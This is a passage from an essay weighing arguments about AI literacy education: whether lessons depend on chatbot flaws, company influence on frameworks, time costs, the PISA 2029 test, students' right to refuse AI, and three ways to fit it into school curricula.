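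These are good lessons in reading, but the conclusion depends on flaws in the AI's output. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so its output needs less checking and it saves more time. If students have learned that AI prose is generic, a vivid AI essay may persuade them that a person wrote it or that their teacher was wrong. The Charleston map demonstration has the same weakness. Nurenberg also teaches that language models are incapable of divergent thinking, a claim that becomes harder to defend with each generation of models.

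Some of his other lessons should stay useful longer. In one, students see how the wording of a question slants the answer, for example by asking whether abortion is safe and then whether it is murder. In another, they compare their own notes with an AI tool's and ask what the tool left out. Even an accurate summary leaves something out, so this question will still be useful when AI tools rarely make mistakes.

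Teachers also need a reason for schoolwork that does not depend on AI doing it badly. Kamperman argues that they now have to explain why they set a literary essay at all. If their reason is that a chatbot would write a poor one, it will disappear when chatbots improve. A more lasting reason is that planning and writing an essay teaches a student to build an argument, however well a chatbot can write.

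### Does teaching users let companies off the hook?

Another objection is that AI literacy makes users responsible for faults that companies built into their products. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar problem, in which the nearest human operator is blamed when an automated machine fails, though they may have had little control over it. If a pupil hands in a reference that an AI tool invented, her school may blame her for not checking it, without anyone asking why the company sold a tool that does this.

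Nurenberg replies that teaching fire safety "doesn't mean you're pro-arson". He teaches AI literacy while protesting against data centres and voting for candidates who challenge technology companies. The comparison is good, but countries also have building regulations and don't rely on children to prevent fires. Lessons are a poor substitute for rules on companies, but they are still needed, because no regulation of chatbots in schools will stop a criminal with a voice-cloning program. A compromise is to teach about the companies as well, which Belshaw makes a condition in *AI Literacy without power analysis is just compliance training*.

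That is harder when the companies help write or fund the teaching. Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025), in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push*, point out that the OECD and the European Commission developed the AILit Framework with Code.org and drew on the "TeachAI community", a project whose advisory committee includes Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. They ask who will profit if schools use more AI. Steinbrueck, in *Are you AI literate?*, sees a bias in the attitudes that frameworks promote. The AILit Framework, for example, encourages the belief that AI can be "a powerful tool for creating positive change".

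The framework as a whole does not read like an advertisement. Few of its activities clearly require pupils to use a generative AI tool, and it teaches them to decide whether to use AI at all. The New York training day, which AI companies helped to fund, included discussion of how AI can weaken students' thinking. Company influence is more likely to show in what a course leaves out. A school can check for this by asking whether a course covers how the company makes money, when pupils should not use its product, and what rival products do better.

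### What would schools have to give up?

A short course takes up little of the school year. A pupil with 25 hours of lessons a week for 38 weeks has 950 hours a year. Beijing's minimum of about six hours is 0.6 per cent of that, while MIT's 32-hour DAILy course, taught in a single year, would take 3.4 per cent.

But advocates of financial literacy, media literacy and first aid can all say that their subject needs only six hours. ASCD's *Schools Don’t Need Efficiency—They Need Focus* (2025) presents Reich's advice on resisting "Christmas tree" thinking, the temptation to keep adding new programmes to a school. What schools give up also matters. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Chalkbeat that AI makes learning to think and solve problems more important, and that schools might have to drop some social studies facts to make room for civics projects. If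 judging AI depends on knowing facts, that exchange could leave pupils knowing less and less able to judge AI.

The timing is also bad because results are falling in the subjects pupils need to check an AI's answers, according to Euronews' *Pupils getting worse at reading, maths and science, PISA study shows* (2026). In *AI Has a Place in Education, Just Not in My Classroom*, Shuller, who teaches literacy to seventh-grade pupils (aged about 12 and 13), prefers a low-tech classroom that concentrates on the foundations of reading. Supporters could reply that pupils who hand their homework to a chatbot already lose reading and writing practice, so six hours spent preventing that would be worth it. That would be a strong reply if lessons reliably changed what pupils do at home, but no study has shown that they do.

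### The dispute over testing AI literacy in PISA

Couture and colleagues raise several of these objections to the OECD's decision to include AI literacy in PISA 2029. They argue that policymakers are promoting AI literacy before anyone has defined it clearly or shown that pupils need it. They also object to the pace, because the OECD had already decided to run the test when it published the draft AILit Framework in May 2025 and allowed only months for comment. They cite the digital education researcher Ben Williamson, who warns that building a measurement system turns AI literacy into a central goal of schooling. They think this will push other subjects aside and make pupils uncritical users of AI.

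Couture and colleagues support this with a word count of the draft framework, which mentions AI 442 times, learners and students about 126 times, teachers 10 times and schools 9 times. They conclude that the framework gives teachers no major role. The count is weak evidence, since a document listing what pupils should learn will mention pupils more than teachers. Their figures on Canadian teachers matter more. Nearly 80 per cent report struggling to cope, and 95 per cent are concerned that staff shortages are harming students. Couture and colleagues also warn that optimism about AI distracts governments from such problems.

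Supporters say the need for AI literacy is obvious and the PISA 2029 test will help to meet it. Schleicher (2026), who directs the OECD's work on education, says in *AI Literacy in PISA 2029* that understanding AI is becoming crucial. According to the OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, the test will provide evidence on whether students have had opportunities to learn to engage "proactively and critically" with a world of digital and AI tools. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues add that countries are already running AI literacy programmes, so somebody should monitor whether they work. They concede that AI literacy is a relatively new field that lacks media literacy's established body of knowledge.

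The critics are right that the definition of AI literacy is unsettled. For example, the OECD's framework includes how people train and design AI systems, but its PISA test leaves this out. The critics are less convincing on evidence of need. To show that schools need to teach AI literacy, researchers would have to establish that pupils judge AI badly, that this harms them, and that lessons help. PISA can address only the first, so a low score in 2029 would not by itself justify a new subject.

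The fear that testing will reshape schools may also be exaggerated. PISA's additional subject changes from round to round, and neither global competence in 2018 nor creative thinking in 2022 became a permanent part of the test. AI literacy might be different because governments were already keen on it.

### Informed refusal

Some educators defend students' right not to use AI. A resolution from the CCCC, an American association of college writing teachers, asks colleagues not to assume that students who refuse generative AI are lazy, defiant or ignorant. It also defends teachers who refuse, partly on grounds of academic freedom. The guide "Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies", quoted in Hult (2025), describes refusal as a conscious and principled choice that writing teachers can make as members of their discipline. Megan McIntyre, who co-wrote the guide, told an interviewer at Xavier University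 of Louisiana that for her, refusal is about being "really well-informed" about the products and their consequences.

On this view, refusing AI requires AI literacy but not much practice in using it. Wicker, in *Digital Divide 2.0*, agrees that graduate students may reach their own conclusions but worries about those who refuse AI without knowing much about it. Some of Wicker's students feared that a university would wrongly accuse them of cheating, and others could not afford the best models. Neither group objected to AI in principle. Teaching them how AI works would not solve either problem, but a clear policy and free access might.

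Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* argues that refusing AI is unrealistic because nearly all students and office workers already use it, and that resistance alone may not prepare students for their jobs. Such widespread use may put people who refuse at a disadvantage, but it does not make their refusal wrong.

A school can teach AI literacy and still respect refusal to use AI if it separates understanding from use. The Indian Community School teaches pupils about AI before giving them access to it. From second grade, at about age seven, pupils sort buttons into categories and look for ambiguous ones that might confuse a machine. From sixth grade they can ask a teacher for access to a particular AI tool for a particular task, though a pupil could learn a good deal about AI without ever asking. Morales wants pupils to recognise when to "walk away".

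If the goal is to prepare pupils for work, it is harder for schools to accommodate those who refuse to use AI, because they won't get much practice at directing it. A school could let these pupils do the exercises on printed AI output, which would teach them to evaluate it but not to write prompts. Whether that is enough depends on their plans, which they may not have at 13.

### Three ways to put it in the curriculum

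A school system can make AI literacy a separate subject, spread it across existing subjects, or set no new goal and strengthen general education.

| Form | Main cost | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subject or course | Lesson time and specialist teachers | Pupils can apply what they learn in the course to AI answers in other subjects |
| Spread across subjects | Training for almost every teacher | Pupils judge AI well only in subjects where they have practised |
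| Stronger general education | Pupils may never learn how AI works | Pupils who read equally well and know as much about a subject judge AI answers about it equally well, with or without AI lessons |

A separate course makes it easy to see who has been taught what. It suits teaching for citizenship, because pupils need to know how AI systems learn from data, and a history teacher probably won't explain this. But pupils may learn to check chatbots in the AI lesson and forget to in other subjects, much as children who learned to program in Logo did not become better at planning. Teachers may also be hard to find, as they were when schools introduced programming.

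Spreading AI literacy across subjects avoids the transfer problem because pupils practise the skill where they need it. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues suggest that maths classes examine how biased samples affect AI predictions, and that history classes debate how deepfakes affect historical evidence. Potkalitsky's *The Knowledge Asymmetry Problem* supports this approach, because checking a mathematical proof takes different knowledge from checking an interpretation of a poem. Potkalitsky would introduce AI only after pupils have some grounding in the subject.

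Leaving AI literacy to every teacher requires many confident teachers, and there are few. Donald reports a Royal Society survey in which only 14 per cent of teachers felt confident in all three parts of AI literacy: how AI works, how to use it, and its effects on people. If those teachers were spread at random, a pupil with ten teachers would have a 22 per cent chance of having none of them. They are probably not spread at random, since about 42 per cent of teachers in schools with many poor pupils said AI literacy was frequently not addressed in teaching at all, compared with 33 per cent in schools with few. This approach could therefore widen the gap that AI literacy is supposed to close.

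Strengthening general education would be the best choice if Hendrick is right that judging AI consists almost entirely of reading well and knowing things. It has benefits whatever happens to AI, and it does not go out of date when a new model appears. But schools have been trying to improve reading for decades, and a government could use "stronger general education" as a reason to do nothing new. This approach would also leave pupils to find out for themselves that a chatbot can invent a source.

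Researchers could randomly assign schools to spend the same number of hours on a separate AI course, on AI exercises within subjects, or on extra reading and subject teaching. Six months later, every pupil would judge the same set of chatbot answers, some on topics they had studied and some on new ones, and take a reading test without AI. If pupils in the extra-reading schools judged the chatbot answers as well as the others did, there would be little reason to add AI literacy as a goal.

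Until someone runs that trial, the least risky choice seems to be to spend a few hours teaching students how AI works and have them practise checking its answers in subjects whose teachers are ready. This costs less than adding a new subject, and if the trial later favours general education, schools will have lost only a few hours a year.
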